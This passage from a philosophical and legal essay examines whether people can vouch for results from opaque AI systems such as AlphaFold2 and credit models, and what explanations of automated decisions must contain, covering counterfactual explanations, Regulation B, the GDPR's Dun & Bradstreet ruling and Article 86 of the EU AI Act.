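People can also accept a result because the process behind it has a good record. This idea, called *process reliabilism*, comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted it to computers in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), under the name *computational reliabilism*. On their view, scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. As Koskinen summarises it, the evidence can come from four sources:

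- verification and validation, which check that the program does its calculations correctly and that the results fit the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the record of successful and unsuccessful earlier uses
- expert knowledge.

Durán and Formanek had simulations in mind. A climate simulation solves equations that people chose, so a programmer can verify that the code solves them. No such equations specify what a trained classifier's parameters should be. Verification can show that the training software worked as intended but not that the classifier learned the right thing, so validation has to provide more of the evidence.

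Suppose a team validates a classifier by checking 1,000 of its labels, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. It can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. In a million images, up to about 3,000 labels could still be wrong, and nobody would know which ones. The estimate also applies only to images like those tested. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes classifiers that sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information that happens to be in the image. Such a classifier could pass every test at one hospital but still fail at another.

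Koskinen agrees that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use opaque AI. She objects that it equates trust with reliance and leaves out who is responsible.

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) tries to fill that gap with a case from biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Nobody can fully follow how it makes its predictions, but biologists had a good way to test them. Every two years since 1994, research groups have competed to predict protein shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and the assessors don't know which group submitted which prediction. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2's predictions were often essentially indistinguishable from the experimental results.

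Ortmann concludes that an opaque system has to be reliable for people to rely on it, but they don't have to trust it. Trustworthy researchers must have tested the system properly and established that it is reliable in the given context. His account therefore still depends on trust in the testers. Biologists who use AlphaFold2, for example, have to trust the organisers of the competition that tested it not to leak the answers, and the assessors to judge fairly.

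This undermines Koskinen's premise 2 but not premise 1. The assessors can take informed responsibility for their claim about how accurate AlphaFold2 was on the proteins in the competition, without understanding how it works. A biologist can pass on that claim and say whom she trusts for it, just as she does with claims about a microscope.

AlphaFold2 can be accurate on average and still be wrong about a particular protein. According to Berkeley Lab, Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with data from protein crystals. The predictions were often "astonishingly accurate", but many parts didn't agree with the data. A chemist designing a drug to fit one pocket of one protein therefore can't rely on average accuracy alone.

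AlphaFold2 is also an easy case because researchers can check its predictions against measured protein shapes. For the borderline liver slides, they can compare a classifier's output only with the judgement of pathologists, who may disagree. A developer can test whether the classifier agrees with a panel of pathologists, but a classifier that does will reflect how that panel tends to judge borderline cases. The people who chose the panel can answer for that tendency in general, but they can't say how the classifier applied it to a slide unlike those the panel saw.

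Some philosophers reply that science should aim for more than correct predictions. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) accepts that reliability may be enough for knowledge but argues that understanding is an aim of science in its own right. That is a good reason to keep studying how AlphaFold2 works, but it doesn't stop a biologist from vouching for a well-tested prediction in the meantime.

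*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) sets out a more direct conflict between three claims, at least one of which has to go:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- Predictions are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established scientific principles.
- Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque.

The paper rejects the last claim, drawing on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge can belong to a community rather than to its individual members. Someone who agrees with Ortmann could more simply reject the middle claim, because a prediction from a process with an excellent record looks like knowledge even if nobody can derive it from principles.

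### Whether human minds are any clearer

If people can't reliably say what caused their own judgements, it may seem unfair to demand this of AI systems. Peters assumes that people are opaque in this way, but psychologists have tested it. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. The experiments that plant hints in questions put to language models have much the same design.

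In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. The researchers then secretly handed them the photograph of the other face and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, some praised details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

These experiments show that people can sincerely give sensible-sounding reasons that are not the real cause, and may not be able to tell. They don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons, because the judgements were quick and about things that hardly mattered. A pathologist who works from written criteria may give a much better account of how she classified a slide.

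Philosophers disagree about whether AI should be held to a higher standard of transparency than people. Ross sets out the two main positions in *AI and the expert* (2022). John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposed regulations would hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than people normally meet or than is necessary. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a higher standard for AI can be appropriate.

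Koskinen thinks the complaint about a double standard doesn't apply to science. Zerilli and colleagues were writing about decisions by people such as judges and officials, whose judgement society often accepts without a complete account of it. Scientists ask for the evidence behind a claim rather than accepting it because it seemed right to a colleague.

There are also practical reasons to ask more of AI than of people. A lender can rerun its model on a corrected file as often as it likes, but a loan officer who looks at the file again remembers her first decision. Asking for the results of such a test takes little effort, and it would be odd not to ask just because people can't take the same test. One model may also decide a million applications, so a hidden fault will affect many more people than one officer's prejudice would. These reasons support demanding more tests but not full transparency,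 which neither people nor large models can provide.

Ross suggests comparing AI with experts instead of ordinary people. A patient can't follow all of her doctor's reasoning without years of training, yet she can reasonably defer to the doctor. On this view, people want transparency mainly as a sign that they can trust a process, and they may use an opaque system if they can establish its trustworthiness in other ways.

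That describes the patient's position well, but other doctors can question her doctor's reasoning, and nobody can do this with a fundamentally opaque system. Duede argued in 2022 that the grounds for believing a deep-learning model reliable differ from those for trusting either an instrument or an expert. If so, we have to rely more on a good record for AI than for either of them, and gaps in that record matter more.

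Peters concedes that people, unlike current explanation tools, can adjust their later thinking and conduct to fit the reasons they have given. A loan officer who says she refused someone because of their low income has given her colleagues a standard to hold her to. If she then approves someone with the same income and a similar file, they can ask why, and she can change her practice. A list of SHAP values has no effect on what the model does next.

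Further work on the swapped photographs shows this tendency. When people who had accepted a swap compared the same two faces again, they tended to prefer the one they wrongly believed they had chosen. Stating a reason can therefore shape later choices even if it doesn't correctly explain the earlier one. This makes human reasons valuable whether or not they accurately report causes, because other people can use them to predict and criticise what someone will do.

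Peters replies that developers can regulate an AI system's behaviour for it, by monitoring the system and retraining it when its behaviour doesn't fit accepted standards. They can, but this is slower and less certain than a colleague changing her mind, as OpenAI's trouble with goblins showed. Language models that write out their reasons may come closer to people in this respect if developers can train them to act consistently on what they write.

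### What people can vouch for

Peters suggests treating epistemic trust and responsibility as matters of degree, since uncertainty comes in degrees too. To deserve trust, developers would have to make their models accurate, have experts validate them, involve scientists in the design, keep monitoring the models, and provide explanations that are faithful enough for the purpose. Research that met these conditions would deserve trust, though perhaps less than research done entirely by people.

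Ratti also treats control over a scientific tool as a matter of degree, and divides it into two parts. *Tracking* is the extent to which the tool meets the standards of the field, and *tracing* is the extent to which scientists can follow how it produced its results. AlphaFold2 scores high on tracking, since it did well in the field's own competition, but low on tracing.

Degrees of responsibility don't by themselves tell a scientist when she may publish. Peters leaves that threshold to scientists and developers, depending on what is at stake. It's often more useful to change the claim than to put a number on the responsibility. Nobody may be able to vouch fully for the claim "This slide shows a tumour", but the person who ran the test can vouch fully for "This classifier agreed with three pathologists on 96% of slides like this one". Readers can then decide what to conclude from it.

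How much this matters depends on how people use the system. If an AI system only suggests an idea and scientists then test it by other means, its opacity doesn't weaken the result. Koskinen and Peters agree on this, and both cite Eamon Duede's work on scientific discovery. A chemist who synthesises a molecule that a model proposed and finds that it kills bacteria can answer for that finding without mentioning the model.

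Language models that search and summarise research are safe only if someone checks what they produce. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) reports a study in which researchers thought aloud while using such tools in the early stages of a project. The researchers couldn't establish where the tools' claims came from, so they checked claims by hand, looked for signs that a source was credible, and restricted what they asked for. They also kept the tools to lower-stakes tasks. A researcher can vouch for a claim if she finds and reads the original paper, but if she only copies the summary, she is vouching for something she hasn't seen.

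When there are too many outputs to check individually, people can still vouch for the results as a whole if they have checked a random sample against a dependable measurement. AlphaFold2 meets this condition for proteins like those in the competition. Ortmann's argument succeeds in this case, and Koskinen's requirement that someone understand how the system works is stricter than necessary.

Her argument is strongest when the right answer depends partly on a value judgement. Suppose sociologists use a language model to sort a million news reports into "protests" and "riots", to find out whether police respond more harshly to one than the other. A human coder can apply written criteria and defend them in a disputed case. The sociologists can also test the model, for example by changing the ethnic group named in a report and seeing whether the label changes. A change would show that something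 is wrong, but even without one, the model may still be treating reports differently because of a district's name or a reporter's style. The sociologists could then publish a finding about police behaviour that actually results from how the model labelled the reports. They should at least have people code a large sample independently and check whether the finding holds there.

Lending combines this difficulty with a lack of evidence. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether refused applicants would have. So its model could have an excellent record on approved loans while nobody knows how good its refusals are. The lender could find out by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse and counting how many repay. Even then, the loan officer could vouch only for a claim about people with files like the applicant's. To vouch for the claim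 that she herself is a poor credit risk, he would have to check whether her file was right about the missed payment and the low income.

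## What an adequate account of a decision must contain

The lender has to tell the applicant something, whether or not anyone can vouch for the refusal. An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" may be asking for causes or for reasons, and the lender may be able to give one without the other.

### Causes and reasons

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) uses a distinction from the philosophy of action. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts for or against a decision. A *motivating reason* is whatever the decision-maker relied on, true or not. Someone who eats spinach for its iron has a motivating reason that isn't a normative one, because spinach isn't a good source of iron. The paper extends this distinction to AI systems. It counts information as a system's motivating reason if the information plays the right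 part in producing the output, without assuming that the system is aware of anything.

In this sense, the missed payment on the applicant's file can be a motivating reason for her refusal, but it can't be a normative one, because she never missed a payment. A lender that knows its model follows Rule A, under which either false entry is enough for a refusal, can therefore explain the refusal without being able to justify it. (Rule B takes both.)

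We can also know that a decision was right without knowing what caused it. Suppose the model refuses another applicant, nobody can find out why, and the lender then learns that he has hidden debts so large that he could never repay the loan. Refusing him was the right decision whatever caused the model's output. But if the model refused him because of his surname, he would still have a complaint about how the lender treated him, even though a fair process would also have refused him.

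### What the account is for

How much the lender needs to know about causes depends on what people will do with the account. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims for the person affected: to understand the decision, contest it, and learn what would bring a different result in future. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates the last two from the broader question of whether using the model is defensible at all. The lender should also want to avoid repeating a mistake.

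**Contesting the decision.** The applicant needs evidence that something went wrong. Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for this evidence. It meets the *triggering* standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which should start a review, and the *overturn* standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. A bank statement showing that she made the payment meets the triggering standard, even if nobody knows which rule the model follows. Reversing the refusal takes more causal knowledge, because under Rule A she would still be refused if the lender corrected only the missed payment. A review can therefore start despite a lot of uncertainty, much of which the lender can remove by rerunning the model.

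**Getting a different decision.** To succeed next time, the applicant needs to know one set of changes that will work. She doesn't need to know what caused the refusal or what else would have worked. But the advice has to be right, since she may spend a year following it. Knowing the model isn't quite enough to ensure that. As Huang and Grote point out, features affect one another, so someone who changes jobs to raise her income may also change her savings. The advice can also become wrong if the lender retrains its model, though the lender could promise to honour it for a fixed period.

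**Checking that the decision was permissible.** This means finding out whether the decision depended on something it shouldn't have, such as race. One sound test can show that it did, but showing that it didn't is much harder, because characteristics can matter only in combination. Huang and Grote describe a hiring model that would still have rejected a woman if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but would have interviewed her if she had been a white man. With ten yes-or-no characteristics of this kind, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test. An applicant can object to a decision once a test shows that her race made a difference, even if she doesn't know how the model used it, but a lender must test much more before declaring a decision free of discrimination.

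To prevent a repeat, the lender has to investigate how two false entries got into one file, which studying the model won't reveal. It may be able to fix the problem before it finds the cause, for instance by asking applicants to confirm their records before the model uses them. The lender can tolerate uncertainty about the original cause if it then checks that the remedy works on new cases.

### Counterfactual explanations

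A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to be different. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender tells someone with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered her a loan if she had earned £45,000. The lender can work this out without looking inside its model, by searching for the smallest change that gives the desired result:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x_i,x')$$

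Here *xᵢ* is the applicant's real file, *x′* is an altered file, *f_w(x′)* is the model's output for the altered file, and *y′* is the output she wants. The first term penalizes missing that output, and the second, the distance *d*, penalizes changing the file more than necessary. The number *λ* sets how much the first penalty counts. The software starts with a low *λ*, finds the best altered file, and repeats the search with a higher *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*.

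In the loan case, let a refusal be 1 and an approval 0, so that *y′* is 0, and let the distance be the number of entries changed. The totals are:

| Change to the file | Total under Rule A | Total under Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| None | *λ* | *λ* |
| Correct one entry | *λ* + 1 | 1 |
| Correct both entries | 2 | 2 |

Once *λ* is above 2, the lowest total under Rule A comes from correcting both entries, and the lowest under Rule B comes from correcting either one. The explanations are therefore:

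- **Rule A:** "If your file had shown neither a missed payment nor a low income, we would have approved the loan."
- **Rule B:** "If your file had not shown a missed payment, we would have approved the loan," or the same sentence about the low income.

The applicant can learn from these explanations, but not from the SHAP shares, whether correcting one entry is enough. The explanations also match the causes under Halpern's 2015 definition for each rule.

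The answer depends on how the software measures distance. If it treated income as easier to change than payment history, Rule B would produce only the sentence about income. Wachter and colleagues accept that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful to report, and suggest giving people several counterfactuals.

### What counterfactuals can't do for someone with a complaint

Huang and Grote think counterfactual explanations are much better suited to planning a new application than to contesting an old decision. Someone planning a new application can assume the lender wants to help, but someone contesting a refusal can't, because the lender may prefer that she doesn't find any mistake.

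A lender that can choose among several true counterfactuals may report the one that suits it best, a practice known as *explanation hacking*. In an example from Huang and Grote, a company using a model to make hiring decisions would have hired Kenji if he had either had another year of experience or been white. The company could truthfully tell him only about the experience. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if the software counts it as a bigger change. They also point out that the features most useful for a complaint, such as race and age, tend to be ones that people can't change, so a single counterfactual can't be expected both to support a complaint and to show people what they could change.

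Even the right counterfactual may be only part of a case. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs at companies that screened applicants with a personality test. If he had learned that a better score would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his illness lowered his score but didn't matter for the work.

Sometimes people also need expert knowledge to see what a counterfactual means. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whose hospital uses a model that predicts he is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. That pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a good argument that the model is wrong about him, provided he knows all this.

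False records, the problem in the loan case, are even harder to find this way. Huang and Grote describe a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. She would spot the mistake if the bank told her what ratio she needed, since she could calculate that hers already met it. But nothing ensures that the software will pick that counterfactual. It would be simpler and more reliable to show her the record, ask whether it is right, and rerun the application if it isn't.

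The refused loan applicant would benefit from the same approach. Under Rule B, the lender might mention only her income. She could get that corrected and receive the loan without discovering the false record of a missed payment, which could then get her next loan application refused.

As a partial remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals with help from a case worker. They would limit the number of tests because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. They admit that this proposal would be expensive. It needn't be in the loan case, because an applicant who disputes two entries needs only three queries, one for each correction alone and one for both together.

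### Whether decision-makers need the system's reasons

People who act on a system's recommendation also need an account of it. Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a personnel manager who puts April among his top three applicants for good but inconclusive reasons. A generally reliable system leaves her out of its own. It may be biased against Black women like April, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice between the two rankings is arbitrary. If he follows the system, he isn't in a position to know that he may be discriminating against April, and Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for doing so.

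They think this leaves employers with a dilemma. If Herbert and the system agree, its recommendation was pointless. If they disagree and he can't see why, the system undermines the responsibility he was there to bear. The first claim is too strong, since agreement with a reliable system could reasonably make him more confident. But he most needs help when they disagree, and a recommendation without reasons gives him very little.

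Baum and colleagues therefore want systems to provide *reason explanations*, which would state the main facts the system relied on, whether each counted for or against the applicant, and how heavily. Herbert could then work out whether he disputes those facts or the conclusion drawn from them. Similarly, a loan officer who is told "the file shows a missed payment in March" can ask the applicant about it.

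A counterfactual explanation gives Herbert less information for judging the decision. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and the system would have recommended her if there had been no bribe. This doesn't show whether the system counted the bribe against her or just stopped counting her Yale degree in her favour. Herbert might agree with one of these and not the other.

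It's less clear how to get reasons out of an opaque model. Baum and colleagues accept that a neural network may contain nothing like a reasoning process. They suggest building a simpler system that gives similar recommendations in similar cases and taking the reasons from it, much as LIME does. But models can make the same predictions on different grounds, as in Thackshanaramana's census study, so the simpler system's reasons might be good ones that played no part in the original recommendation. If the loan officer can correct the file and rerun the model, he should trust that result over any list of reasons.

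### Idealized and deceptive explanations

Some critics think lenders shouldn't use opaque models for such decisions at all. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reports Cynthia Rudin's view that people should stop using black-box models when the stakes are high, because explanations of them "must be wrong". An explanation simpler than the model has to differ from it somewhere. If it never differed, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model.

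Sullivan replies that science has never required strict truth and commonly uses deliberate distortions, or *idealizations*. She argues that a distortion should be judged by whether it is part of a successful idealization or is deceptive. But she finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations both suffer from "idealization failure", and she suggests ways to reduce it.

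Simplifications differ in how they affect what people do next. Suppose a model's score rises with income along a slight curve, and the lender tells an applicant that it rises in a straight line. If she follows the resulting advice and gets the loan, the simplification did her no harm. Telling the applicant under Rule A that each entry contributed half is also a simplification, but it wrongly suggests that correcting one entry would help.

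This kind of deception can be unintentional. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) distinguishes intentional from unintentional deception, which can arise from a method's limits or from people's own biases. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warn that people tend to trust explanations too much, which leaves them vulnerable even to explanations that follow best practice, and demonstrate the problem in a user study.

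Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether there is a general duty to avoid black boxes. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, would give priority to models that people can follow directly. They also cite Scott Robbins, who thinks the requirement to explain should apply to particular decisions rather than to all AI systems. Other critics say that a right to explanation would hold AI to a higher standard than people now apply to companies and governments. Some of them would assess a model's effects on society instead. Huang and Grote object that this leaves the affected individual with no role. Müller takes a middle position, that people are owed "justification to an extent" that depends on the stakes.

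Rudin's position is strongest in cases like lending, where transparent models often perform about as well as opaque ones, so a lender that chooses an opaque model ought to be able to show what it gains. The applicant could have seen at once from a transparent model that both entries mattered. But it would have refused her too, because it would have received the same two false entries.

### When an explanation shifts the blame

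An explanation can also make the wrong party look responsible. Lima and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. People blame others partly for the reasons they acted on, so a system that appears to give reasons may seem to deserve blame itself, which would draw attention away from its developers. And once a decision subject has learned what would have changed the result, other people may think she had control over it. Developers could take advantage of both effects.

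Lima and colleagues cite only indirect evidence for this. In earlier studies, people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. People also trusted explanations too much, and misused them even if they had a background in AI. These findings make the argument plausible, but they don't show that adding an explanation moves blame from a developer to anyone else. To test this directly, researchers could show two groups the same harmful decision, give only one group an explanation, and ask both whom they blame.

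The objection is more convincing when it concerns who has to do the work. Lima and colleagues note that in US employment law, the victim must prove that the employer deliberately treated them worse. A company that gives people tools for finding discrimination in its system can also leave them to find it themselves, although they neither control nor understand the system.

The wording of an account also matters, because it can blame the wrong person. If an applicant never missed a payment, "We refused you because you missed a payment" blames her for something she didn't do. "We refused you because a credit bureau reported a missed payment, and we did not check the report" gives the same cause and makes clear who did what.

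Reason explanations carry a similar risk for the loan officer, because they are meant to make him responsible. That is fair if he has time to check the reasons and authority to overrule the system. But if he has three minutes for each file and a manager who questions every exception, the explanation mainly gives the lender someone to blame.

### Four tests for an account

These arguments suggest four tests:

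1. **Intervention.** Someone has changed the factors that the account names, together as well as separately where necessary, and the model responded as the account implies.
2. **Stability.** The account's claims survive reasonable changes of method, such as a different baseline or a new random seed.
3. **Purpose.** The account gives its readers what they need for what they are trying to do, including where the data came from if they may want to dispute it.
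4. **Stated limits.** The account makes clear what nobody has tested or can find out.

An account that passes the purpose test but fails the intervention test is still inadequate. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, describes a dilemma between explanations that are faithful to the model but unusable and explanations that people find helpful but that have little to do with what the model did. An applicant needs an account that is both faithful to the model and usable.

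Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose a stricter version of the stability test. Different explanation methods with the same goal should agree, and each method should also be reliable by itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. For two models *f* and *f′*, the last requirement is

$$D(f,f')>\varepsilon'\;\Rightarrow\;d\bigl(X(f),X(f')\bigr)>\delta'$$

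where *D* measures how much the models differ, *d* measures how much their explanations *X* differ, and the context determines the thresholds *ε′* and *δ′*. Some well-known methods fail this. Schuster and Boge cite a study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered. Many of the maps looked strikingly similar whether the network had been trained or just had random parameters. SHAP with a clean baseline fails too, because it gives the same shares under Rules A and B. Comparing it with integrated gradients would not have revealed this, so the extra requirement is well worth adding.

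Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations can be wrong, but they think consistency is generally the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy, because there is no known right answer to compare them with. A claim such as "income contributed half" does lack a known right answer, but the lender can check "correcting your income would have got you the loan" by rerunning the model. An account made up of claims that can be checked this way needs to rely much less on consistency between methods.

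The test of stated limits resembles causal humility, a principle proposed for claims about fairness (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, *Causal Humility*, 2026). The principle requires analysts to disclose the assumptions that matter, keep their claims open to challenge from other defensible causal accounts, accept "unresolved" as a legitimate finding, and match the strength of their claims, and of any action based on them, to the evidence.

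Zanna and colleagues applied three standard methods for inferring causes to the same US census data. The first found a direct link from sex to salary and several indirect ones. The second also found a path from sex to salary, but none from race. The third could establish a definite path only from marital status. An auditor who had used only the second method might have reported that race doesn't affect salary, when she knew only that this method had detected no path in these data. Zanna and colleagues suggest recording each claim on a "Causal Card" as stable, sensitive to assumptions, or unresolved, along with what the institution did in response.

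Their proposal concerns claims about whole populations, where nobody can rerun history with people of a different race. A lender explaining one refusal can usually rerun its model, so it has less excuse for leaving a question unresolved. But the link they draw between evidence and action also applies to single decisions, as the last of the following accounts shows.

### Three accounts of the refusal

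Suppose the lender's model follows Rule A, and the lender sends the applicant this account:

> Your payment history and your income contributed equally to our decision. Improving either one will increase your chances.

The account fails the intervention test because correcting either entry alone leaves the refusal in place. The lender could still defend the account's first sentence by pointing out that SHAP and integrated gradients agree on it. The account misleads the applicant if she wants to reapply. It also leaves out what the file contains and who supplied it, so it doesn't help her complain, and it doesn't state its limits.

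A better account would be:

> A credit bureau reported that you missed a payment in March, and a payroll firm reported an income below our minimum. We did not check either report. The model still refused your application when we reran it without one of the reports, but approved it when we removed both. If the reports are wrong, you can send us a bank statement and a payslip, and we will decide again. We have not tested whether your age or address affected the result.

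This account passes all four tests for an applicant who wants to contest the refusal or apply again. It doesn't specify how much each of the two entries contributed, but she doesn't need that to do either. It would not satisfy a regulator checking for discrimination, but it states plainly that the lender hasn't tested for that.

Now suppose that the lender has deleted the model and can't rerun anything:

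> Your file contained a report of a missed payment and a report of a low income. We no longer have the model that refused you, so we cannot establish whether these reports caused the refusal. We have asked both firms to check them. A loan officer will then make a new decision without using the old result.

This account makes no claim about what caused the refusal, so there is nothing for an intervention to test. It is still adequate for contesting the decision, because the applicant can see and correct her records and the lender no longer relies on a result it can't explain. She is better off with it than with the first account, even though the first sounds far more informative. But it can't show whether the old model discriminated against her or how many other people it wrongly refused. The lender would have had to keep the model to find that out.

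## What the law requires when the cause is uncertain

European and American law can both require the lender to tell the applicant why it refused her. If she sues for compensation, the court has to rule for one side or the other, and so decide who bears the loss, even when nobody can establish the cause.

### What companies must explain in the EU

In the leading European case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell the customer, known in the court papers as CK, how it had reached that result. The firm objected that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

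The firm had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. This was of little use to her and may not have been true. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the score the firm disclosed to CK suggested her credit was very good, yet the actual assessment had led to a refusal. An Austrian court ruled against the firm in 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had complied, although it had disclosed nothing more.

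CK went back to court, and the judges asked an expert what the firm had to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

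The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to get the result. People need this explanation to contest the decision, so it must let them understand which of their data the system used. The explanation is required even if the system is complex.

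Providing the algorithm or a description of every step doesn't satisfy this duty, because neither is concise or easy to understand. The expert's formula alone would therefore not have been enough.

The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. Dun & Bradstreet, for example, can't describe an equal weighting if it reached the result another way. But a lender with an opaque model may not know what procedure the model applies, beyond a long series of multiplications. The CJEU said the Austrian court could instead accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed CK's result. A lender can find that out by rerunning its model, even if nobody understands how the model works inside.

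This suggestion concerned one case and doesn't make every true counterfactual adequate. Under Rule A, either false entry is enough for a refusal, while Rule B requires both. A lender using Rule A could truthfully tell the applicant that correcting either entry alone would not have changed the decision. To explain the procedure it applied, the lender would also have to tell her what would have happened if both were corrected.

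The applicant's most useful right may be a simpler one in the same article of the GDPR, the right to see the data a company holds about her and check that it is correct. She would see both false entries and could then demand that the lender correct them.

Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they can't decide alone what to withhold. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that excluded such access as a general rule. The Austrian judges had worried that a company could give false information if nobody could check it. The CJEU didn't require companies to disclose everything on the expert's list, so people like CK may have to rely on an authority or a court to check the information.

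These rules apply to decisions made solely by automated means, but the CJEU interprets that category broadly. In an earlier case about the German scoring firm SCHUFA, it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains. A lender is therefore still covered if its loan officer approves whatever the model recommends, but it might not be if the officer really weighs each file.

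### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 fills part of that gap. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human made the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the applicant would rely on the GDPR if the refusal were fully automated.

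The right to an explanation under Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, those rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that weren't postponed or already in force started to apply on 2 August 2026.

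A lender could still argue that it owes nobody an explanation yet, because the provision that classifies credit scoring as high-risk has been postponed. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. On a literal reading, Article 86 might not apply to a model in use today until December 2027, and might not apply afterwards either without such a change. The applicant could reply that legislators chose not to postpone Article 86, and that the lender's reading would give it almost no effect for sixteen months. Both arguments are reasonable, so she would be unwise to depend on Article 86 alone.

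The content of the right is also open to argument. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations to cover the specific data used and how they led to the outcome, in enough detail for people to recognise a violation of their rights. That would help someone who suspects discrimination, but a lender could argue that the law requires only the "main elements" of the decision. Before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published a comment questioning how much the new right would add to the GDPR, though its author still expected the right to be useful.

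### Principal reasons in the United States

American law requires less explanation but covers more lenders. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific, principal reasons, whether or not it used AI. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The lender might tell the loan applicant that its reasons were "missed payment" and "insufficient income". She would then know what to check, but not whether correcting one entry would change the decision.

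The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender that uses a points system may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. The choice can change the answer. Suppose she scored 10 points for payment history and 20 for income:

| | Payment history | Income |
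|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 20 |
| Average among people who only just qualified | 30 | 35 |
| Her shortfall | **20** | 15 |
| Average among all applicants | 32 | 50 |
| Her shortfall | 22 | **30** |

Payment history is the main reason by one method and income by the other. SHAP has the same baseline problem, and the commentary in effect permits either baseline. The choice of baseline hardly matters with two factors, since the lender can report both, but it matters more with fifty because the commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

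A points system at least gives each factor its own score, which an opaque model may not do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2022), which enforces these rules, confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. According to the summary of the accompanying circular in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a lender still has this duty even if its model is too opaque for the lender to identify the reasons. In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model. Lenders had to be able to check the approximation's accuracy, which might be impossible for some models.

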